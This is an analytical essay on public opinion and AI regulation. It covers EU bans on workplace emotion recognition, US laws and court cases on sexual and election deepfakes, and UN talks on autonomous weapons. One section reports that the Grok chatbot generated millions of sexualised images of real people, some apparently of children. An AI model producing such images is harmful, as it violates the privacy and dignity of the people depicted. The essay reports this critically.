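A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025, but enforcement has been slow to start. *EU AI Act Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* (2026), a compliance guide from Secure Privacy, advised companies to check their systems before national authorities "begin enforcement actions". Secure Privacy sells compliance services, so it has no reason to play down the risk of a fine. The Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, and the German regulator says each system must be assessed individually.

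The emotion recognition ban may work even if no one is fined. Large employers have lawyers who read Article 5, and few would risk a fine of up to 7% of turnover to measure staff engagement. But a small company that buys an online interview tool from outside the EU may not know that the tool infers emotions from faces. Applicants may not know either, and would then be unlikely to complain.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet its duties on high-risk systems. These systems include the emotion recognition that remains legal, so the detailed rules for police and shops that use it will take effect later, while the workplace ban applies in full. Parliament approved the changes in June while "maintaining the law's main provisions" (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for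 simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

The revision of the EU AI Act was meant to lighten the law, but it kept all eight original bans, including those on emotion recognition and live facial recognition. Companies had pressed for simpler rules, and lawmakers eased paperwork requirements and deadlines. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

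### Why the less noticed use got the cleaner ban

Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition software in workplaces, schools, policing and border control, but the final Act bans it only in workplaces and schools. The science behind it is no stronger at a border than in an office, and a false reading can do a traveller more harm than it does an employee, since it might contribute to a refusal of entry. The difference seems to be who wanted to use the software. Ministers who run police forces and border agencies sat in the Council and could block the law. Employers had no seat there, and the companies selling to them were small or, like Microsoft, had already left the market.

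Public opinion could also explain that pattern. In Stockwell and colleagues' survey of British respondents, 60% wanted to ban the tracking of students' or employees' engagement, but only 34% wanted to ban police from using biometrics to detect lies in interviews. The Act draws a similar distinction between employers and police. Because the governments' interests matched public opinion, this case can't fully separate their effects. The timing suggests the governments' interests are the better explanation, since negotiators knew the interior ministries' views throughout, but nobody had shown them a poll of Europeans on emotion recognition at work.

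Live facial recognition also has benefits that people can picture, such as the arrest of a wanted rapist at a station, and the Home Office publicises such arrests. Detecting that a worker looks bored benefits the employer and harms the worker. Politicians risked very little by voting to ban workplace emotion recognition, but could expect criticism after the next terrorist attack if they voted to ban live facial recognition.

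The campaign against live facial recognition may have made the technology harder to restrict, because the publicity gave police and ministers a reason to defend it. But the campaign probably still achieved something. The Commission's leaked draft had no ban, according to the Greens, and the final Act has one that applies in every member state unless its parliament votes otherwise. Without the campaign, EU police might have been as free to use the technology as British forces are.

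Disapproval of workplace emotion recognition was widespread wherever pollsters measured it, but it led to no protests, and no politician lost an election over it. It probably meant that no one defended the technology once regulators had proposed a ban. Most of the European employers who might have used the software at scale hadn't started, so the ban, like San Francisco's, took little away from anyone.

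## Deepfakes in sexual images and in elections

The EU's 2026 ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people is one of many recent laws against deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings of real people made or altered with AI. Anyone can now turn a clothed photograph of a classmate into a convincing nude within minutes. Similar software can clone a candidate's voice and fake an admission of incompetence shortly before an election.

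Large majorities of Americans want rules against deepfakes in sexual images and in elections, and most states have passed some. But Congress has legislated only on sexual images, and federal judges have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii.

### What people told pollsters

The news site Tech Policy Press commissioned YouGov to survey 1,136 registered voters in September 2024. Williams (2024), in *Poll*, reported that 77% thought social media platforms should have to remove "nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery" immediately once someone reports it, and 5% said no. Other respondents were asked the same question about "sexually explicit digital forgeries", and 87% said yes. In that group 9% were unsure, compared with 19% in the first, while the share who said no was almost the same. The clearer phrase seems to have persuaded people who had not understood the question,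 since few had opposed removal.

Voters were less certain about punishment, with 56% supporting criminal penalties for people who make or share such images, 15% opposing them and nearly a third unsure. Only 14% of men and 8% of women knew of an incident among their friends, colleagues, children or local community.

Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) describes a later, broader survey from August 2025. In it, 84% agreed that individuals should have protection against unauthorised AI copies of their voice and likeness, including 84% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats. Of all respondents, 81% agreed that platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes just as they remove copyrighted music. Respondents rated a list of statements that all favoured more protection, which probably raised agreement somewhat.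 The questions didn't mention sex or elections, so the survey can't show whether people would treat sexual and election deepfakes differently.

The best evidence on public opinion about election deepfakes comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which briefs respondents and shows them arguments for and against each proposal before they answer. In its 2024 survey, more than eight in ten Republicans and Democrats supported a ban on deepfakes in political campaign advertisements, The Fulcrum reported. Overall support was 84% and had changed by no more than a few points when the programme asked again in July 2025, according to the University of Maryland. In the 2025 survey, 80% also wanted clear labels on all publicly shared deepfakes.

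Support for restrictions looks weaker when a question includes a trade-off. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group that opposes many of these laws, commissioned a Morning Consult poll published in June 2025. In it, 60% of voters thought AI-generated content was a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it. But when asked to choose between stopping deceptive content and protecting free speech, they favored free speech by 47% to 37%. In FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), 81% were concerned that officials could abuse such rules to suppress criticism.

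FIRE assumed in its question that stopping deception requires giving up some free speech, which supporters of narrow laws would dispute. However, the Maryland respondents had also read opposing arguments, and more than 80% still wanted a ban. Many voters probably want a ban but distrust the politicians who would write it.

People encountered political deepfakes far more often than sexual ones. *Poll Indicates Broad Support for Regulating AI-Generated Media Related to Elections* (Bernard, 2024) reports that in a Tech Policy Press and YouGov poll of 1,118 voters in August 2024, 58% believed they had seen AI-generated political content in their feeds, up from 47% in June. Congress still regulated sexual deepfakes first, so familiarity and majority support were not enough to produce a federal law on election deepfakes.

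### From school cases to a federal law

In October 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys had used AI to make nude images of them. The same month, a classmate did this to a 14-year-old girl in Aledo, Texas. Her mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to take the images down. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before the company removed it. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days.

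Nearly every state already had a "revenge porn" law against sharing real intimate images without consent, so legislatures could extend an existing crime to cover synthetic images. The number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace*. It had reached 48 by July 2026, according to Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026). Of all state deepfake laws, including those on elections and fraud, 87% date from 2024 or later.

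Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, as its other main sponsor. The girl from Aledo and her mother campaigned for it. Cruz said Snapchat removed her images only after his office contacted the company. Melania Trump began supporting the bill in early 2025. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, whose platforms it would regulate, also supported it.

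The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Both opponents were Republicans, and one, Thomas Massie of Kentucky, called the bill a slippery slope that invited abuse.

The polls were favourable before the vote, but they don't explain the timing. The trigger events, the school cases in late 2023 and the Swift images in January 2024, came first, and Cruz introduced the bill months before Tech Policy Press asked voters about removal. Opinion may also have hardened after those events, but there is no comparable earlier poll to check this.

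### The crime, the removal duty and the objections

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. A fake counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image did not concern a public matter. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

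The Act's duties for platforms began a year later, on 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that they cover websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' own content. These platforms must let people report an intimate image published without consent, and must remove the image and any duplicates within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

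The strongest objections were to the removal duty, the part voters liked best. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that 48 hours is too short for a small platform to check whether a complaint is genuine. A platform risks a fine if it leaves an unlawful image up but faces no penalty for removing a lawful one in good faith, so it has a strong incentive to delete before checking. The exceptions to the crime, such as the one for matters of public concern, do not apply to removal requests. Critics also feared that the duty would push encrypted messaging services to scan private messages.

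The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image-based abuse, made a similar complaint. It welcomed the new criminal offense but thought the removal duty was open to misuse and might give victims false hope. Trump gave critics an example of possible misuse in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too because nobody was treated worse online. He was probably joking, but he often complains about news coverage, and the agency that enforces the duty answers to him.

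Supporters replied that the duty covers only intimate images. A request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent to publication. Platforms have handled copyright complaints in much the same way for decades, but US copyright law penalises people who knowingly make false claims and lets users contest a removal, and the Act does neither. Still, a slower process would be useless to many victims, because an image can spread through a school in an afternoon.

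### Grok and the first year of enforcement

The worst known case came before the removal duty took effect. At the turn of 2026, X users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Users could ask for this in a public reply to someone's photograph, and Grok would post the result under it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The estimate is based on a sample, so the true number could be well above or below it.

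Musk at first treated the images as a joke. He asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and replied "perfect" to the result, according to *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026). As news reports increasingly mentioned children, he said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. Critics said this merely put a price on abuse. X then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse images, in some cases because X reported them. Victims have sued xAI, which has also sued a user.

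Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X. The European Commission also opened an investigation later that month under the EU's law on online platforms. The US Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue people who make sexual deepfakes of them.

Britain already had much of the law it needed. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent had been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. Parliament voted in 2025 to make creating one a crime as well, but the government did not bring that offence into force until early 2026, after the scandal. In the EU, a 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise the sharing of such images by June 2027. The AI Act's new ban goes further because it covers the AI systems that make them. EU lawmakers were already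 revising the Act when the scandal happened.

In the United States, the FTC sent reminders of the coming duty to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The day after the duty took effect, the FTC warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. It wrote that they appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. Because the Act doesn't ban the tools themselves, the agency objected to the missing process instead. In September 2026, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked the public to report platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline. Enforcement therefore depends partly on victims who know about the law and are willing to complain to the platform and then to the government.

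A Minnesota law lets the state fine technology companies whose products enable people to make AI nudes of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). A House committee heard the bill in February 2026, weeks after the Grok scandal, and the legislature passed it by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in July and again in September, partly on the grounds that a company that truly feared harm would not have waited almost three months to sue.

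The lawsuit continues, and xAI has some chance of winning. Masnick, who has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) that legislators wrote the ban so broadly that it is clearly unconstitutional. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) responds in a brief that xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it. To win such a challenge, the company has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. The near-unanimous vote may have contributed to the drafting problem, since legislators who agree on the aim have less reason to argue about the wording.

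### What states did about elections

Only five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Ryan counted 33 by July 2026, though the laws in Massachusetts and Hawaii were no longer in effect. Most of these laws allow a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer, and many apply only in the 90 days before an election. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as the states that prohibit deceptive political deepfakes even when labelled.

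Congress has passed nothing comparable. Some congressional Republicans and the Trump administration have instead pushed for preemption, in which the federal government bars states from making their own rules. Public Citizen warned in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that this would cancel the state laws without any meaningful federal replacement.

In February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to work on detecting and labelling such content and to respond to it appropriately, but did not promise to remove it. Google and Meta also required political advertisers to disclose AI-altered images. That September, Adobe, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI made similar voluntary commitments on sexual images, including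 a promise to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate".

The accord did little to restrain Musk, whose company X had signed it. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, published a parody advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Musk shared it on X without the label.

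Governor Gavin Newsom of California condemned the video and cited it in September when he signed AB 2839, a law on deceptive election content. But the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that legislators had introduced the bill in February, before the video appeared.

Kohls sued within minutes of the signing. The courts have now considered four laws in three states.

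| Law | What it restricts | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election | Suspended it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms had to remove reported election deepfakes within 72 hours | Struck it down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Reckless sharing of deceptive media that may harm a candidate or change votes | Struck it down in January 2026 |
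| Minnesota's 2023 law | Knowingly sharing a realistic fake near an election, without consent and with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result | Refused to suspend it, without deciding whether it is constitutional |

The judge struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. California's removal duty resembled the Take It Down Act's and gave platforms a day longer to comply. But only Congress can make an exception to Section 230, so a state that wants to require platforms to remove election deepfakes needs Congress to act, no matter how many of its voters support the requirement.

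Minnesota's law survived its first test on procedural grounds, according to the appeal court's decision, much of which is reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court found that Kohls could not challenge the law because it did not cover his videos, since nobody would reasonably take a labelled parody for real. The other plaintiff, state representative Mary Franson, could challenge the law because she had shared the Harris video without a label. But she had waited 16 months to challenge it, and had voted for it herself.

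X has separately challenged the same law. The judge rejected its Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it was likely to break the law, which requires intent to influence an election (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). The free speech question remains open in both cases.

### Why political speech gets more protection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a good deal of false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court overturned a law against lying about military medals, and held that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because the speaker knows it is false. The government can punish some lies, such as fraud and defamation, but these are narrow categories with their own requirements. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California applied these principles to a deepfake law, AB 2839, and ruled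 against it.

Judge John Mendez first found that the law regulated speech by topic, because it singled out content about candidates, election officials and voting. It also allowed lawsuits over fakes that could hurt a candidate but not over flattering ones, and it set more lenient rules for candidates and broadcasters than for ordinary people.

The judge then asked whether the law stayed within the limits of defamation or fraud. Only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation, and a fraud claim requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result. AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and it let anyone who received the fake sue.

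Since no exception applied, California's law had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The state must have a compelling reason for the law and must restrict speech as little as possible to achieve its aim. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling reason, citing evidence that deepfakes can mislead voters, including the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

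Mendez found that California's law restricted more speech than necessary. The state could have limited it to lies about when and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who had suffered harm to sue. It could also have relied on existing law, fact-checking and replies from the candidates. The state's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up, but the judge thought California had not shown that the alternatives would fail. He also found the law too vague, and objected to the disclaimer it required on satire, which could fill the whole screen in many videos and, he wrote, "would kill the joke".

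Hawaii's law failed for related reasons when Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also joined the California case. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad response to deepfakes. California has appealed its losses, so the law could still change.

The legal analysis is different for intimate images at nearly every stage. Like a law against election deepfakes, a law against fake intimate images singles out speech by its content, so a court may still apply strict scrutiny. But a naked picture of a private person contributes nothing to public debate, and the Supreme Court gives speech on purely private matters less protection. The victim is a particular person, who can say whether they consented. Corrections also do little to help the victim. A candidate can reply to a fake quotation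 by publishing the real one, but a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her is humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake.

State supreme courts in Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have therefore upheld revenge porn laws, in some cases under strict scrutiny. A guest on MPR News (2026) said that, for much the same reason, Minnesota had a better chance of defending its nudification ban than California had of defending its election law.

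Courts upheld revenge porn laws largely to protect privacy, since a real picture exposes something its subject had kept private. A deepfake exposes nothing true, which weakens the comparison. The Supreme Court has not ruled on sexual deepfakes of adults. In 2002 it protected computer-generated sexual images that involve no real child, but did not decide whether altered photographs of real children are protected. The criminal provision of the Take It Down Act looks fairly safe from legal challenge because it requires intent or harm. A removal duty without those limits, or a ban on tools that also have lawful uses, will be harder to defend.

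### What public opinion added

Support for removing sexual deepfakes ranged from 77% to 87%, and 84% supported banning election deepfakes from campaign advertisements. Because support was about equally high for both restrictions, it can't explain why Congress acted only on sexual deepfakes, or why only the laws on election deepfakes kept failing in court.

Public opinion can't explain much about differences between states either. The Maryland researchers found 74% support for labelling deepfakes even in very Republican states, and 85% in very Democratic ones, so a majority in each of the 17 states that have never passed an election deepfake law almost certainly wants a rule. Policy in those states is not congruent with majority opinion, but responsiveness is nearly impossible to measure when opinion varies so little.

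The victims probably made a larger difference. It is difficult to vote against a bill when a teenager describes what a classmate did to her, and the Take It Down Act had such a witness from the beginning. Election deepfakes usually harm a politician who has a press office, and they also harm voters, who rarely know that a fake deceived them. Members of Congress who voted to restrict election deepfakes would also have been restricting their own side's advertising. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a legal guide from the firm Wiley, notes that campaigns and the committees that support them have begun using AI imitations, and Trump shared an AI-generated image of Harris during the 2024 campaign.

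Companies also responded differently to the two kinds of rules. The large platforms already prohibited sexual images posted without consent, so the removal duty mostly required them to do what they had already promised, but faster. X and the Babylon Bee sued over California's election laws, and NetChoice, the trade association behind the 2020 facial recognition poll, filed a brief against the state. xAI's suit over Minnesota's nudification ban suggests that companies will also fight rules on sexual images when the rules threaten a product. Even so, that ban faced almost no political opposition.

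Judges made the final decision on election deepfakes, and polls were not a reason for them to decide differently. Judge Mendez agreed with the public that the danger was real but still struck down the law. A constitutional court can block laws and voters can't easily influence it, and a right to free speech is meant to have that protection. San Diego's opponents of licence-plate cameras could win by persuading a few council members, but a state that loses in court has to write a narrower law or win on appeal.

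Legislators have begun to look for narrower laws. *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026), a proposal from a Utah state senator, would ban certain deepfakes in political advertisements for 45 days before an election. Its definition closely follows Minnesota's, including the requirement that the person intend to injure a candidate or influence the result, and its ban covers only people who act knowingly or recklessly.

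Public opinion most likely mattered by removing the political risk of restricting deepfakes. Few legislators expected to lose votes by opposing fake nudes or fake candidates, which helps explain margins such as 409 to 2 and 197 to 1, and why states copied one another so quickly. Both causes had broad public support, but only for sexual deepfakes could legislators build on a legal approach that courts had already approved, the one used in revenge porn laws. Nothing similar existed for lies about politicians.

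## Autonomous weapons

A government that restricts its own weapons may face an enemy that has not. Legislators did not have this problem with deepfakes or street cameras. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A few already exist. Israel's Harpy drone looks for enemy radar and dives into it, and the people who launched it can't call it off once it has found a target, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023).

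Most people in most countries tell pollsters that they oppose autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty to restrict them.

### What the polls found

In three international surveys, the polling company Ipsos used the same question to ask people how they felt about the use of autonomous weapons in war. Respondents first read that the United Nations (UN) was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", and that these differ from today's drones, whose targets people choose.

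In January 2017, 56% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 24% favoured them. Opposition rose to 61% in late 2018, when Ipsos surveyed 18,795 adults in 26 countries (Ipsos, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, 2019). It was 61% again in a survey of 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021, with 21% in favour and 17% unsure (Ipsos, *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). Ipsos did not survey the same countries each time, so small changes in the average may not reflect changes in opinion.

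The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, paid for the two later surveys. The wording of the question slightly favours the campaign's position, since it mentions moral implications but no military advantages. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, also publicised a figure of 75% opposed that excludes respondents who were unsure.

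Support was highest in India in both later surveys, at 50% in 2018 and 56% two years later, though Ipsos warned that its Indian respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Israelis were evenly split in 2018, with 41% on each side, but by the winter of 2020–21 opponents outnumbered supporters in every surveyed country except India. Opposition was strongest in Turkey in 2018 (78%) and in Sweden in the next survey (76%). Opposition also increased with age, from 54% of people under 35 to 69% of those aged 50 to 74.

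In the last survey, where opponents could give more than one reason, 66% of them said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42% that they might malfunction and 24% that they would be illegal.

In May 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons", varying the term at random. The answers did not differ significantly, so the nickname seems to have had little effect. Overall, 55% opposed the weapons, according to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013). Opposition was higher among active-duty military personnel, at 73%, although a sample of 1,000 can't have included many of them.

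In the newest large survey, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated the autonomous system least appropriate.

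The same people were fairly tolerant of military AI in general. Those who thought AI benefited society were the most supportive, followed by those who were more willing to use military force. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Some of them may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary because other countries will have it. The survey took place in January 2026 and did not include India and Israel, the two countries where Ipsos had found the most support for autonomous weapons.

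### How firm the opposition is

Polls have a legal use here that they lacked in the other cases, because a provision in the laws of war called the Martens Clause refers to the "dictates of public conscience" as a guide where no treaty covers a matter. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in 2012 when it argued for a ban on autonomous weapons. The argument is much weaker if people oppose these weapons only as a first reaction to an unfamiliar idea, and two groups of experiments have tested whether they do.

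Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published the better-known experiment in 2016. Among respondents who answered a plain question much like Carpenter's, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Others first read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

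In *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter replied that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but had not asked anyone to imagine one malfunctioning or killing civilians. Carpenter also argued that conscience is what holds people back when breaking a rule would be useful. Some Americans will accept torture if told in a survey that it will stop a bomb, but they may still object to it morally. When Horowitz asked the plain question, more people had again opposed the weapons than supported them.

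Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, accepted that people start out opposed to autonomous weapons and said he had not tried to measure the public conscience. He argued that people know little about these weapons, so what politicians and campaigners tell them will shape their views. He also pointed out that a plain question can't distinguish dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons, since a pacifist would oppose both. He had not tested a scenario in which the weapons performed worse, but expected it to increase opposition.

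Carpenter is more convincing on how to measure people's moral views, and Horowitz on how those views might change in a real debate. A government that wants these weapons will certainly say that they protect its soldiers, while its critics will point to malfunctions and civilian deaths. The 2016 experiment doesn't show how people respond when they hear both arguments.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three common objections separately: that the weapons make more mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for the mistakes, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. In June 2022, they had 999 American adults read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone whose remote pilot picks the target, or with an autonomous drone whose software picks it.

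The researchers gave groups of respondents different information about how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations. They then asked which drone the commander should use.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No information | 7% |
| Same for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | About 61% |
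| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% |

The last three percentages follow from the study's odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not, so 7% corresponds to odds of about 0.075. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds. Telling them that the piloted drone was somewhat riskier multiplied the odds by another 10.2, to about 1.55, or 61%. Describing the piloted drone as much riskier had no statistically significant further effect.

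The doubling suggests that people normally assume autonomous drones are less accurate than piloted ones. A separate sample of 300 Americans, who received no figures, estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

The other two objections made less difference. A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for unlawful deaths, but its members were no more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone respondents preferred.

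The researchers questioned 836 of the original respondents again a month later. Those more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, though many had still chosen it when it was safer for civilians.

Even so, about a third of respondents preferred the human pilot when they knew that this put civilians at much greater risk. In Ipsos's 2018 survey, 52% of American respondents opposed the weapons, and 70% of those opponents, or 36% of all American respondents, said that machines should not be allowed to kill. The similarity may be a coincidence, but both figures suggest that only a minority of Americans would object to the weapons no matter how well they worked.

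The majority in the polls is still meaningful. Someone can choose the safer drone in a hypothetical scenario and still want a treaty, because armies may exaggerate how accurate their weapons are. Rosendorf and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no technology could yet tell lawful from unlawful targets as well as humans can. Public opposition to a weapon because of its mistakes is reasonable if the weapon does make them.

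The campaign responded to doubts about its polls by saying that the results had not changed. Mary Wareham, its coordinator, said in 2021 that public feeling against the weapons "has not diminished". Unchanged results show that people give the same answer to the same short question, but not that they would keep to it after hearing a general argue for the weapons. Rosendorf and colleagues advised campaigners to use moral arguments as well as warnings about accidents, since the warnings could lose their force as the technology improves.

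### What the governments agreed in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states meet in Geneva. The member states decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has produced results much closer to the polls, though its resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding. In 2023, 164 states supported a resolution from Austria and 43 other sponsors that called for urgent action, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). India, the country whose public is most favourable to the weapons, voted against it, as did Russia. In 2026, 163 states, more than four fifths of the UN's members, supported a resolution on the weapons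 (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. In August, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their joint call for international rules, saying that "the risks have intensified" (ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that member states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

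Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over five days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but he gives the wording at each stage. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

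The treaty's supporters made larger concessions overnight on Friday. By about two in the morning the draft proposed negotiating an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia still objected, reportedly to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. By half past three the draft proposed only to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

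They adopted this version on 21 November 2026. A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Any binding protocol will again need consensus.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. But the decision does not stop or narrow any use of the weapons, so it isn't a restriction. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding treaty.

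### Why the majority did not prevail

A consensus rule makes failure likely even when very few states object. If each of the 128 states had a 1% chance of refusing a text, independently of the others, there would be a 72% chance that at least one would refuse. In Geneva, the objectors included some of the states with the most to lose from a ban. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

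Public opinion seems to have made little difference to governments' positions on autonomous weapons. The table compares Ipsos's 2018 poll results with what the same countries' governments wanted in November 2026.

| Country | Public opposed to the weapons | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 41% | Against binding rules |
| Brazil | 46% | Proposed a binding protocol |
| United States | 52% | Against binding rules |
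| Russia | 59% | Against binding rules |
| Belgium | 63% | Proposed a binding protocol |
| Mexico | 64% | Proposed a binding protocol |

Brazilians were among the least opposed to autonomous weapons, but their government helped to lead the push for a treaty. Russians were more opposed than Brazilians or Americans, and their government did the most to stop it. The polls were taken eight years before the vote, and six countries are too few to prove much, but this is not the pattern we would expect if governments were responding to public opinion.

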